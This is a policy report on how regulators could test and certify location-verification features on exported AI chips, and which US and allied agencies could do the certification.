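Suppose the server is in Singapore, about 2,000 km from the nearest part of China. A signal would need at least 13.3 ms to get there and back, so an X1 that answers in 5 ms cannot be in China. If it answers in 15 ms, it could be in China, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, because congestion or an indirect route can slow a reply. In an extreme example from IAPS, messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

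A fast reply can therefore clear a chip by showing that it is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. An owner who delays the reply makes the chip harder to clear, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst about any chip they cannot clear. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location, since it must be within the maximum distance implied by each reply time.

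Malaysia is a fairly easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a server right beside a chip there would need a reply within 1 ms to show that the chip is not in China.

### Why the limit uses the speed in a vacuum

No link can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum, but light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond. At the fibre speed, a 15 ms round trip would put the X1 within 1,500 km of Singapore and clear it. Most internet traffic travels through fibre, but some radio and laser links are faster. Over such a link, a chip 2,000 km away could in theory answer in just over 13.3 ms, and the fibre calculation would wrongly place it within about 1,330 km of the server.

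The vacuum limit makes it harder to clear chips that are where their owners say they are. In IAPS's worked example, a message took 4.665 ms to travel one way between a chip in Tokyo and a server in Osaka. If the message travelled at fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. If it travelled at vacuum speed, the possible distance grows to 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. Based on trials with real network delays, IAPS expected that the vacuum limit might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time. Operators could reduce these failures by placing servers closer to the chips.

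IAPS calls these failures "false negatives", but Burga's draft rule uses the same term for the opposite error, in which a smuggled chip passes. A standard would have to define its terms. In this section, a "false alarm" is an alert about a chip that is where it should be, and a "missed diversion" is a smuggled chip that passes.

Another approach is to estimate the location from typical delays. An unsigned paper with the same title as IAPS's, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and proposes that servers measure the delays between one another and fit a curve that covers about 95 per cent of the observations. It cites research with a median error below 100 km, but a median does not limit the error of an individual estimate. The curve also describes ordinary traffic and does not account for an owner trying to deceive the server. A certificate should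 therefore state whether a distance is a physical limit or a statistical estimate.

Vendors can make the method sound more certain than it is. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, calls it "physically impossible" to fake a position nearer to the server than the real one. If the server is honest and the key is still inside the chip, this is true for distance limits based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but not for those based on its slower speed in fibre. GeoComply sells location-checking technology and could gain business if Congress required such checks.

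### Testing the chip and the servers

The laboratory would first try to extract the X1's signing key, to find out how difficult that is. A FIPS 140-3 certificate for the security module could supply some of the evidence. GeoComply's paper calls the key "unextractable", but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which hold such keys, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie said that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and difficult to remove.

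Next, the laboratory would check that each answer is fresh by replaying old replies and confirming that the server rejects them. It would also have to confirm that the X1 itself produces the reply the server times. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine handles the messages. The unsigned paper says this processor should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. If the processor could answer the timed message itself, the check would locate the processor instead of the X1. The laboratory could test this by adding a 10 ms delay between the two and seeing whether the measured round trip grows by 10 ms.

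Accurate timing also depends on how long the X1 takes to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. It is safer for the server to require fast signing and subtract nothing from the measured time. If it subtracted the normal signing time, an owner who made the chip sign faster could make it appear closer than it is. The unsigned paper suggests taking about 20 measurements and keeping the shortest, which makes sense because congestion can only lengthen a round trip.

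Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. They tested 24 Nvidia H200s with a program in which parts of the chip race one another, and the order of finishing forms a fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the server would have to subtract from the response time to estimate the chip's distance. A variation of just 1 per cent in the running time, or 29 ms, would change that estimate by 4,350 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and call for more research before anyone relies on the method.

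The servers need testing too. If a server's records put it in Singapore when it is in southern China, smuggled chips near it could pass the check. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the servers shifted a target's estimated position by about 700 km. GeoComply's paper proposes that servers regularly check one another's positions. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which presents a method for auditing where cloud computers are, recommends dedicated servers because they give the auditor more control over each step.

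### What demonstrations have measured

The most detailed results on AI chips come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud providers and timed messages to the machines from a public network of measuring devices. For a B200, 169 devices responded. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its registered location was wrong, which made its delay impossibly short. Timings from the others placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. For an older V100, with fewer measuring devices nearby, the error was up to 270 km.

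Another test in the paper shows how much the servers matter. A machine in Sofia measured its delay to 30 public servers, and the smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly accepted the claim that the machine was in Sofia, but it also accepted the claim that it was in Reykjavik.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test a location check like the X1's. Alpay and Alpay calculated distances using the speed of light in fibre. Using its speed in a vacuum would widen the B200's smallest circle from 79 km to about 119 km. The timed replies came from the host computer's network port, while a separate test identified the chip from its internal timing, and the hosts did not try to cheat.

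Location checks have also been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, but the published accounts give few details. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that one demonstration used servers from Google's Cloud Run service, but gives no accuracy figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 version "rudimentary". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, claims that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and mentions working H100 prototypes, but does not describe a test. Given the speed of light, a 50-mile (80 km) limit would require a reply within about half a millisecond. The demonstrations make it credible that an H100 can take part in a check, but they don't establish how often the check would be wrong.

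Nvidia has also developed its own location check, which Reuters first reported in December 2025 in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the optional software measures delays to Nvidia's servers, with accuracy similar to that of other internet services.

A laboratory should not accept a database lookup as proof of a chip's location, because the databases may not be accurate enough. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) used measured network delays to check two commercial databases that list the locations of internet addresses. For 6 per cent of the 113,655 addresses, at least one database gave a location that the delays ruled out.

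Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors the health of chips in data centres. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program on each machine sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's release post describes daily checks that use signed evidence from the chip to verify that its configuration is genuine and up to date. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

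Neither the release post nor version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a delay-based location check. Instead, customers assign their own machines to "compute zones", which can represent data centres or countries. Like the location labels in NIST IR 8320, a zone does not show where a chip is. Fleet Intelligence could show Commerce that a genuine chip was still reporting, but Commerce would need other evidence of the chip's location.

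### A hundred alerts a day

A small error rate can create a lot of work. If 100,000 chips are checked daily with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, investigators would receive 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. The ten thousand X1s alone would produce ten a day.

Investigators should take an alert more seriously when more chips are missing. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were in China and the check caught 99 per cent of them, about half of the first day's alerts would be real, compared with about one in eleven if only ten chips were there.

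The check's operator could wait for two failures in a row before sending an alert. If failures were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every ten days. But chips in the same data centre share a connection, so a damaged undersea cable could slow every X1 for a week and set off ten thousand alerts. The unsigned paper recommends looking for a consistent pattern over hours or days. Investigators should also group alerts by data centre and look for network faults first.

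To measure the false-alarm rate, a laboratory could place chips at known permitted sites and run the check under different network conditions. If it sees no false alarms in *n* independent trials, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A claimed rate of 0.1 per cent would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm. The trials would have to cover many days and networks, because a laboratory could infer little about the rate elsewhere in Malaysia, or on other days, from 3,000 checks run over one connection there in an afternoon.

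To measure how often the check misses a diversion, the laboratory could place chips outside the permitted area and count how many pass. Alpay and Alpay's 11 correct rejections out of 11 are too few to show that the error rate is low, since the true rate of missed diversions could be as high as 24 per cent even if the trials were independent. Under the vacuum limit, an honest server should never clear a distant chip that holds its own key, so any missed diversion would point to a stolen key, a faulty server or a flaw in the protocol. The laboratory would have to attack the system to find these problems, because repeating ordinary measurements would not reveal them.

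According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations want location checks validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. The group objects that nobody can validate the checks at that scale without deploying them. A pilot with a few thousand chips in several countries could supply much of the missing evidence on false alarms.

### What a certificate can cover

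A laboratory can test the X1's design once, but it cannot certify how a network of servers will behave over the following years. The table covers the design and the network separately.

| Property | Test once for each chip design and firmware version | Audit during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Resistance to extraction | New attacks and signs of tampering |
| Fresh challenge | The chip signs each new challenge itself | Servers use unpredictable numbers and never repeat them |
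| Timing | How quickly and consistently the chip signs | Server clocks, network routes and congestion |
| Server security | Whether the chip connects only to approved servers | Each server's position, software and physical protection |
| False alarms | Failures caused by the chip | The actual rate in each country and data centre |
| Missed diversions | Attacks on the chip and protocol | Test chips in known places and surprise inspections |

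A change to the server network could therefore weaken the check without affecting the X1's certificate. If an operator replaced the Singapore server with one in Tokyo, the same chip in Malaysia might no longer respond quickly enough to rule out its being in China.

Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers update the firmware and run the servers, while exporters or chip owners would start the checks when BIS asked. This would be convenient, but the maker of the X1 would run the system that could reveal problems with its own sales. An independent auditor should at least be able to inspect the servers and run unannounced checks.

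The network's cost is uncertain. In 2024 IAPS expected a few dozen servers to be enough and estimated that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone, which matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Renting existing cloud servers could cost less, but an auditor would still have to confirm their locations.

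Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to a location check. A standard would therefore need a deadline for the first response after delivery and a limit on how long an installed chip may go without responding. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so they would need inspections instead.

### How much confidence is "significant"?

The Chip Security Act's phrase "significant confidence", which the bill leaves undefined, could cover very different levels of performance.

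Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips. Without any check, an official could be 99 per cent confident that any particular chip was still in a permitted place. If one check misses 1 per cent of the diverted chips, another misses 30 per cent, and neither gives false alarms, the official could be 99.99 per cent confident in a chip that passed the first check and 99.7 per cent confident in one that passed the second. Both figures are high, but the first check would miss 10 diverted chips and the second would miss 300.

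Commerce should therefore limit the share of diverted chips that a check may miss, instead of asking for confidence in each chip. For example, it could require a check to flag at least 99 per cent of diverted chips within a week, with false alarms on no more than 0.1 per cent of daily checks. Commerce would also need a separate requirement for the key's resistance to attack, because an error rate from ordinary use does not measure how well the key withstands a determined attacker. A laboratory could fail the X1 against limits like these, even if Commerce chose different numbers, but it cannot fail the chip against "significant confidence".

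## Which bodies in the United States and allied countries could do the work?

Governments in the United States and allied countries already run the kind of scheme the X1 would need, but for products such as encryption software, smart cards and firewalls. NIST has the most suitable system for accrediting laboratories and reviewing their reports. The laboratories with the most practice at attacking hardware are probably in Europe and at the US Energy Department. Only BIS can give a certificate any effect on exports, so any scheme would have to combine several bodies.

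### NIST's validation programme

NIST issues FIPS 140-3 certificates through its Cryptographic Module Validation Program. Before the programme existed, each federal office judged encryption products for itself, without common requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). BIS would face the same problem if each licensing officer had to judge the X1's key protection separately.

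NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme and serve as its validation authority. A maker hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module and send a report to the programme. Reviewers there check the report, send questions back to the laboratory, and issue the certificate once they are satisfied. Laboratories and NIST both charge fees, as NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains, so chip makers would pay much of the cost of evaluating their chips.

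Another part of NIST, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), accredits the laboratories. NIST's *Testing Laboratories* (2017) lists the other conditions, which include a cooperative research agreement with NIST and a promise to act honestly and ethically. Individual testers have to pass an exam. NVLAP can open a new field of accreditation when a government agency asks for one, so BIS could request one for location checks. This would fill the gap in Burga's proposal, which lets chip firms hire unaccredited evaluators.

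NIST's accreditation rules are looser than BIS's January 2026 rule in two ways. NIST requires a laboratory to be in the United States only if it tests products for federal identity cards, whereas BIS requires American headquarters. NIST also allows a "first-party" laboratory, which can belong to the product's maker if it is organisationally independent, according to NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025). The accreditation handbook refers to such laboratories for tests of cryptographic algorithms, which compare a product's output with known answers. Anyone can repeat those tests, so the maker has little to gain by cheating. An attempt to extract the X1's key is much harder to repeat, so BIS should not accept that test from the maker's own laboratory.

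NIST's legal authority covers what federal agencies use, not what companies export. A federal agency that needs encryption must use a validated module, and the validation programme treats unvalidated encryption as no protection. Canada only recommends that its departments use validated modules. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes NIST as a "non-regulatory" agency.

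NIST appears never to have certified a product for export-control purposes. Its validations cover a module, not the company that makes it or the people who buy it. For example, its current list of modules under review includes one from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2019. A BIS officer therefore could not treat a NIST certificate as a sign that anyone had considered the export risk.

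NIST has procedures for withdrawing a certificate, a step that most of the chip proposals neglect. The manual describes how to handle disputes over certified modules, and the public database separates active certificates from historical and revoked ones. Certificates generally last five years, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security. That is longer than the roughly three-year life of an AI chip, so BIS could not rely on expiry to remove a broken design and would have to ask NIST to revoke the certificate.

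### How quickly could NIST review a chip?

The programme had 181 modules in process on 26 November 2026, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, down from Lawlor's figure of 236 for September 2025. Waiting times also seem to have improved. Of the 13 modules waiting for a review to begin, nine had reached that stage within the past month. The other four, all from the memory company SK hynix, had been there for at least 11 months, for reasons not given in the list. A review cannot start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

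One Intel module shows how slow the process was until recently. It spent at least 341 days on the list and reached the final stage in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks the programme. It waited 250 of those days for a review to begin. The review took about 50 days, and the laboratory then took 40 to answer the reviewers' comments.

Lawlor estimated that even a typical validation at Level 1, which has the least physical protection, took about a year, including only two to four months of testing. A chip maker that waited a year for a certificate would lose about a third of the chip's useful life. Under the Chip Security Act's timetable, the maker would have only about three months between the proposed rule and the requirement.

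A shortage of reviewers seems to have been the main cause of the delays. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme, and said it was growing while its resources shrank. NIST staff acknowledge the problem in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), which says that reviews have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. The project behind the paper, which includes Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, has built a demonstration system that lets laboratories submit test evidence in a standard digital form.

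Automation could help a lot with the X1's firmware, since each new version may need another review. It would help much less with the physical attacks, where reviewers have to judge whether a laboratory tried hard enough.

AI chips would add few products to the queue, because only a handful of companies design them. Even a dozen designs a year would be a small addition to the 181 modules on the November list. Finding reviewers who understand the chips would be harder. Eight of the listed modules are confidential, and none of the other 173 is described as an AI accelerator. But the list does include protected blocks inside larger chips, such as cryptographic sub-chips from Samsung and Kioxia and the part of Apple's processors that stores keys, for which Apple seeks Level 3 for physical security. NIST could therefore review the X1's security module without changing the programme much, but it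 would need new expertise to review the rest of the board.

Money for that expertise would have to come from fees or Congress. NIST received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost $12 million over several years, much less than either amount, but Congress has not assigned any of NIST's money to certifying AI chips.

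### NIST's chip-security research

NIST's hardware-security programme plans research that would be directly useful to the X1's evaluators. In one project, researchers would use electron beams to extract data from prototype chips, then check whether proposed defences prevent this. In another, they would publish a collection of deliberately faulty chip designs and repaired versions, so that engineers could test which security tools detect the faults. A laboratory could also use the collection to show its competence before testing a real product.

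In 2015 NIST also published a working example of "trusted geolocation" for cloud computing, meant to keep customers' data on servers in approved places with the cloud operator's cooperation. This gives NIST some experience with location, but not with an operator who wants to hide where the hardware is.

The programme has also brought chip companies and officials together. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of 98 people in February 2024. Matthew Areno, an Intel engineer, told the meeting that Intel's own teams had modelled threats differently, which made sharing information slow and difficult. Lok Yan of DARPA argued that a measure of security means little without a threat model, and that the model has to be updated as threats change. If teams within one company had this difficulty, BIS could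 hardly compare the claims of rival chip makers until somebody imposed a common threat model.

Adam Golodner, an adviser to the Semiconductor Industry Association, praised NIST's global acceptance and its "pedigree for getting security 'right'". This is good evidence that industry would work with NIST. But Golodner was recommending something like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose flexibility he liked. Companies adopt it voluntarily and adapt it to their own needs. A licensing test has to be rigid enough for the X1 to fail it, and NIST might lose some of industry's goodwill if its work began to determine which chips companies could sell abroad.

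Companies accept FIPS 140-3 partly because it opens the federal market to them. Rekhi and colleagues report that participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop wanted to use federal purchasing in the same way for chips, and that suitable purchasing requirements and pilot programmes could make secure hardware easier to afford. If federal agencies bought AI chips with certified security modules, makers would have a reason to seek certification even before BIS had settled its export policy.

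### The AI centre inside NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on AI models, not chips. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers, tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign systems. The list does not include work on chips. In May 2026 the centre agreed to test models from three companies before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff who can find dangerous capabilities in a model would not necessarily know how to extract a key from a chip.

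The centre is also small, and its leadership is unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's head is now acting director.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that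 the centre had been ordered to stop.

Some people quoted by ABC News fear political interference, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. For chip certification, the risk of interference seems more important. If the White House wanted a large sale to go ahead, a certifier that answered to it and kept its findings secret would have little protection against pressure to approve the chip.

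Congress could make the centre more stable by establishing it in law. In June, a House committee approved a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress does so, it would make more sense for the centre to advise on how people use chips to train models, and for NIST's hardware and cryptography staff to work on the chips.

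### Can other countries trust NIST's standards?

The most serious damage to NIST's reputation came from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. Dual_EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*. At each step, it multiplied *P* by *s* to get the next secret number, then multiplied *Q* by that new number to produce its output.

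In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that this design could contain a backdoor. Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. If the current secret number is *s*, the output reveals most of the information about the point *sQ*. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, multiply the correct point by *d*, and obtain *sP*, which gives the generator's next secret number and therefore every later output.

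The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the points, and nobody outside it could tell whether it had kept such a number. In 2013, reporters concluded from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and removed it from its recommendations the following year.

Testing would not have prevented the problem with Dual_EC, because the weakness was in the standard itself. A laboratory could truthfully report that a product implemented the standard correctly. A badly chosen standard for the X1 could likewise give every certified chip the same flaw.

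NIST's wider record is much better. It chose AES, now the world's most widely used encryption standard, in an open competition that two Belgian cryptographers won. After the Dual_EC affair, outside experts urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. That is reasonable given the NSA's expertise, but other countries will want to see how NIST handled the advice.

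A second suspicion now looks much weaker. A US standard adopted in 2000 included elliptic curves that depend on unexplained "seed" numbers, also from the NSA. Some people worried that the NSA had tried many seeds to find one that produced a curve only it could break. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

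A backdoor in those curves is therefore much less plausible, because someone searching for a weak curve would have had to choose the seeds rather than use whatever the clock gave. The finding does not clear Dual_EC of suspicion. This explanation came 26 years late, which shows how long suspicion can last when nobody records where a number came from. If NIST writes a standard for AI chips, it should publish the reason for every constant and design choice from the start, as Aarne and Petrie recommend for chips that rival states would share.

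### Other American candidates

BIS already has some experience reviewing products. For certain encryption products, an exporter must send BIS a technical description, with a copy for reviewers at the NSA, and wait 30 days before using a licence exception. One review can cover many sales of the same product, as Burga wants for AI chips. But the officials examine documents and do not try to break the product. BIS has no hardware laboratory, and it would judge the certificates while also carrying out the administration's export policy.

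The NSA runs the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States. As in NIST's programme, private laboratories accredited by NVLAP do the testing. Agencies that buy commercial security products for classified and military systems generally have to choose from NIAP's list. NIAP accepts only products that meet one of its approved protection profiles, so it would need a profile for AI accelerators before it could evaluate the X1.

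NIAP could draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack hardware, which would be very useful for choosing the threat model. However, NIAP bases its profiles mainly on tests that any laboratory can repeat with the same result. Such tests work well for firewalls but less well for key extraction, where a skilled attacker tries methods that aren't in the profile. The NSA's involvement would also revive the suspicion that surrounded Dual_EC. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, a Malaysian buyer might reasonably wonder whether it had approved a chip with a weakness it could exploit.

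CISA defends civilian government networks and coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. If a researcher extracted the X1's key, CISA could tell the maker and BIS and arrange a repair before the method became public. But it does not certify products, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Handling bug bounties and flaw reports, as CNAS wanted it to do, is therefore a more realistic job for it than evaluation.

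The Energy Department's national laboratories have the most relevant equipment. Sandia National Laboratories makes its own chips for nuclear weapons and has long designed seals and tamper-detecting enclosures, including some for arms-control inspectors. Its engineers have worked for decades on devices that are left with people who want to deceive the owner.

The laboratories also know how often such protection fails. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos studied 94 kinds of security seal and found quick, cheap ways to defeat all of them. That result gives reason to doubt that seals on server racks will be enough for the X1. It also shows the value of evaluators who try to defeat the protections they assess.

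CNAS wanted Energy Department staff in its NIST-led working group, but did not propose that the department's laboratories evaluate chips. The laboratories can do paid work for companies, although weapons and other government projects come first. They have no power to certify commercial products, so another body would have to issue certificates based on their findings.

| Candidate | Relevant legal authority | Expertise | Laboratories and staff | Independence |
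|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Security standards for federal systems | Cryptographic modules and measurement | Accredits private laboratories; about 15 people run the validation programme | Answers to the Commerce Secretary; makers pay the laboratories |
| BIS | Export licences | Export law, buyers and their owners | No hardware laboratory; short of staff | Also answers to the Commerce Secretary, and carries out export policy |
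| NIAP | Approved products for national security systems | The NSA's knowledge of state attackers | Private laboratories, which NIST accredits | Part of an intelligence agency |
| CISA | Defence of civilian government networks | Handling reports of security flaws | Lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | Does not make export decisions |
| Energy Department laboratories | None over exports or commercial products | Attacks on hardware, seals and enclosures | Their own chip facilities, with other work taking priority | No role in licensing, though they buy many AI chips |

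### What allies have agreed to recognise

Common Criteria is the easiest way to get a certificate that several governments would accept. More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which saves a chipmaker from repeating the same evaluation in each one. Some members issue certificates, and the rest only accept them.

Since 2014, members have normally had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, the second of seven assurance levels. The limit rises to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several member countries write together and their governments approve.

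This ceiling would matter a great deal for the X1. At EAL2, evaluators check that a product resists attackers with only "basic" ability, and at EAL4 they assume a somewhat stronger attacker. Makers of bank cards and passport chips usually ask laboratories to test against attackers with "high" ability, which is closer to what a smuggler with ten thousand X1s might pay for. If a French laboratory tested the X1 to that standard, other members would have to recognise the result only as far as EAL2, though BIS could choose to accept the rest.

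Even full recognition would not be an endorsement. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, a certificate carries no warranty from Canada or any other body that recognises it. A member can accept that a laboratory evaluated the X1 properly and still refuse to buy it or allow its export.

Malaysia also issues certificates under the arrangement, so its national body could in principle certify the X1. But the attackers the chip has to resist might also be in Malaysia, so BIS would need to list the certifiers it accepts instead of accepting every member automatically.

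### The European scheme

The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. A certificate from one EU country is valid in all of them for up to five years. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. Private bodies can issue certificates at the lower of the scheme's two assurance levels, "substantial", but certificates at the higher level, "high", must come from a national authority or a body it has approved.

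EUCC's testing against the most demanding attacks mainly covers two groups of products with which European laboratories have long experience. The first is smart cards and similar devices, whose small secure chips resemble the X1's security module. The second is "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals, which erase their keys if someone opens the case. Nobody has shown that the methods used to test these products would work on a board like the X1's, but the laboratories that test payment terminals would be a good place to start.

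EUCC also requires a company with a certificate to watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their effect. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company does not fix them. BIS could require the X1's maker to send it the same analysis. But EUCC would not oblige a European certifier to warn BIS before warning the public, so the two would need a separate agreement.

### National bodies and Taiwan

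Six of the eight allies in the table below issue Common Criteria certificates. The United Kingdom stopped issuing them in 2019 and now only accepts certificates issued by other countries. Taiwan is outside the recognition arrangement and neither issues nor accepts them.

| Ally | Responsible body | Role under Common Criteria | Place in CNAS's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Issues certificates | Not mentioned |
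| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | Accepts certificates only | Partner for wider AI agreements |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Issues certificates | Only as part of the EU |
| France | National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | Issues certificates | Only as part of the EU |
| Netherlands | TrustCB, a private body under government supervision | Issues certificates | Priority, for its role in the chip supply chain |
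| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Issues certificates | Priority, for the same reason |
| South Korea | IT Security Certification Center | Issues certificates | Priority, for the same reason |
| Taiwan | None in the arrangement | Neither issues nor accepts as a member | Priority, for the same reason |

Canada would be the simplest partner for NIST, because they already run the validation programme together. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also approves its own Common Criteria laboratories, under rules it updated in *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025). It could review the X1's security module under FIPS 140-3 and certify a wider part of the chip under Common Criteria. Like NIAP, however, it belongs to an intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment.

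Germany, France and the Netherlands have the strongest combination of certifiers and hardware laboratories, largely because European companies make so many of the chips in bank cards and passports. Japan and South Korea have done fewer evaluations of such chips, but their companies make memory and other parts for AI chips. The United Kingdom could still contribute research, since ARIA paid for the flexHEG papers. Its AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISSI but also specialises in models.

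CNAS chose its four priority countries for their place in the supply chain rather than their skill at evaluation, though three of them have both. The exception is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but other governments have no duty to recognise a certificate from a Taiwanese body.

Taiwanese companies can still get certificates elsewhere, as Winbond did for its flash memory. Phison, which makes storage devices, had two modules in NIST's queue in November. Taiwan's government could help evaluators check that the chips leaving TSMC match the certified design. Its officials or an approved laboratory could pick finished X1s at random and send them abroad for imaging.

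No allied government appears to have publicly offered to evaluate governance features on AI chips. ARIA's research funding comes closest, but it paid for designs and analysis, not for testing companies' products. An American plan that depends on allied laboratories would therefore have to begin with negotiations.

### Three ways to divide the work

The quickest arrangement would keep everything in the Commerce Department. NIST would write requirements for the security module and the location check, NVLAP would accredit private laboratories, and the validation programme would review their reports. BIS would then decide how much weight to give a certificate for each buyer. Most of this could start with an instruction from the Secretary. But the same Secretary would oversee the standard, the certificate and the licence. A Secretary who wanted the Malaysian sale to go through could put pressure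 on the staff responsible for all three, and a validation staff of about 15 would find it hard to resist.

A second arrangement would use Common Criteria. NIAP and allied certifiers would write a collaborative protection profile that named the chip's owner as an attacker. Laboratories in Europe could do the physical testing, and BIS would publish a list of the certifiers it trusted. To reduce the risk that a maker picks a lenient laboratory, the certifiers could assign chips to laboratories at random, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for testing their guarantee processors. This arrangement would give allies a real share in the result. But even a collaborative profile would raise the recognition ceiling only to EAL4, so BIS and its partners would need an additional agreement to recognise tests against stronger attackers. The X1's maker might also have to send detailed circuit designs to a foreign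 laboratory, which could require an export licence.

The third possibility is to match the evaluation to the buyer's risk. Private laboratories would test chips for established cloud companies, while an Energy Department laboratory would attack any design meant for buyers like the Malaysian shell company. NIST would issue both grades of certificate, and CISA would receive reports of new flaws. This would reserve the scarcest experts for the sales where the buyer is most likely to attack the chip. The weakness is that the Energy Department might classify the most useful findings, so allies and honest buyers would have to accept the stronger certificate without seeing the evidence for it.

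## Do security experts think such certification could be done?

Experts have published much more on whether chip makers can build governance features than on whether anyone can certify them. Researchers who have examined the engineering mostly think that today's chips can support a useful location check and that stronger features need years of work. Certifying that a feature resists a hostile owner is harder, because even an excellent laboratory can report only on the attacks it tried.

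### How soon could chip makers build the features?

In April 2026 Ansari still relied on CNAS's estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security, and that it would take another four years for enough of the secure chips to come into use. On those estimates, a company that started in January 2027 would have its hardware ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

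The estimate is for features that can withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS doubts that existing protections could do this. Firmware updates could deliver weaker versions of the features much sooner.

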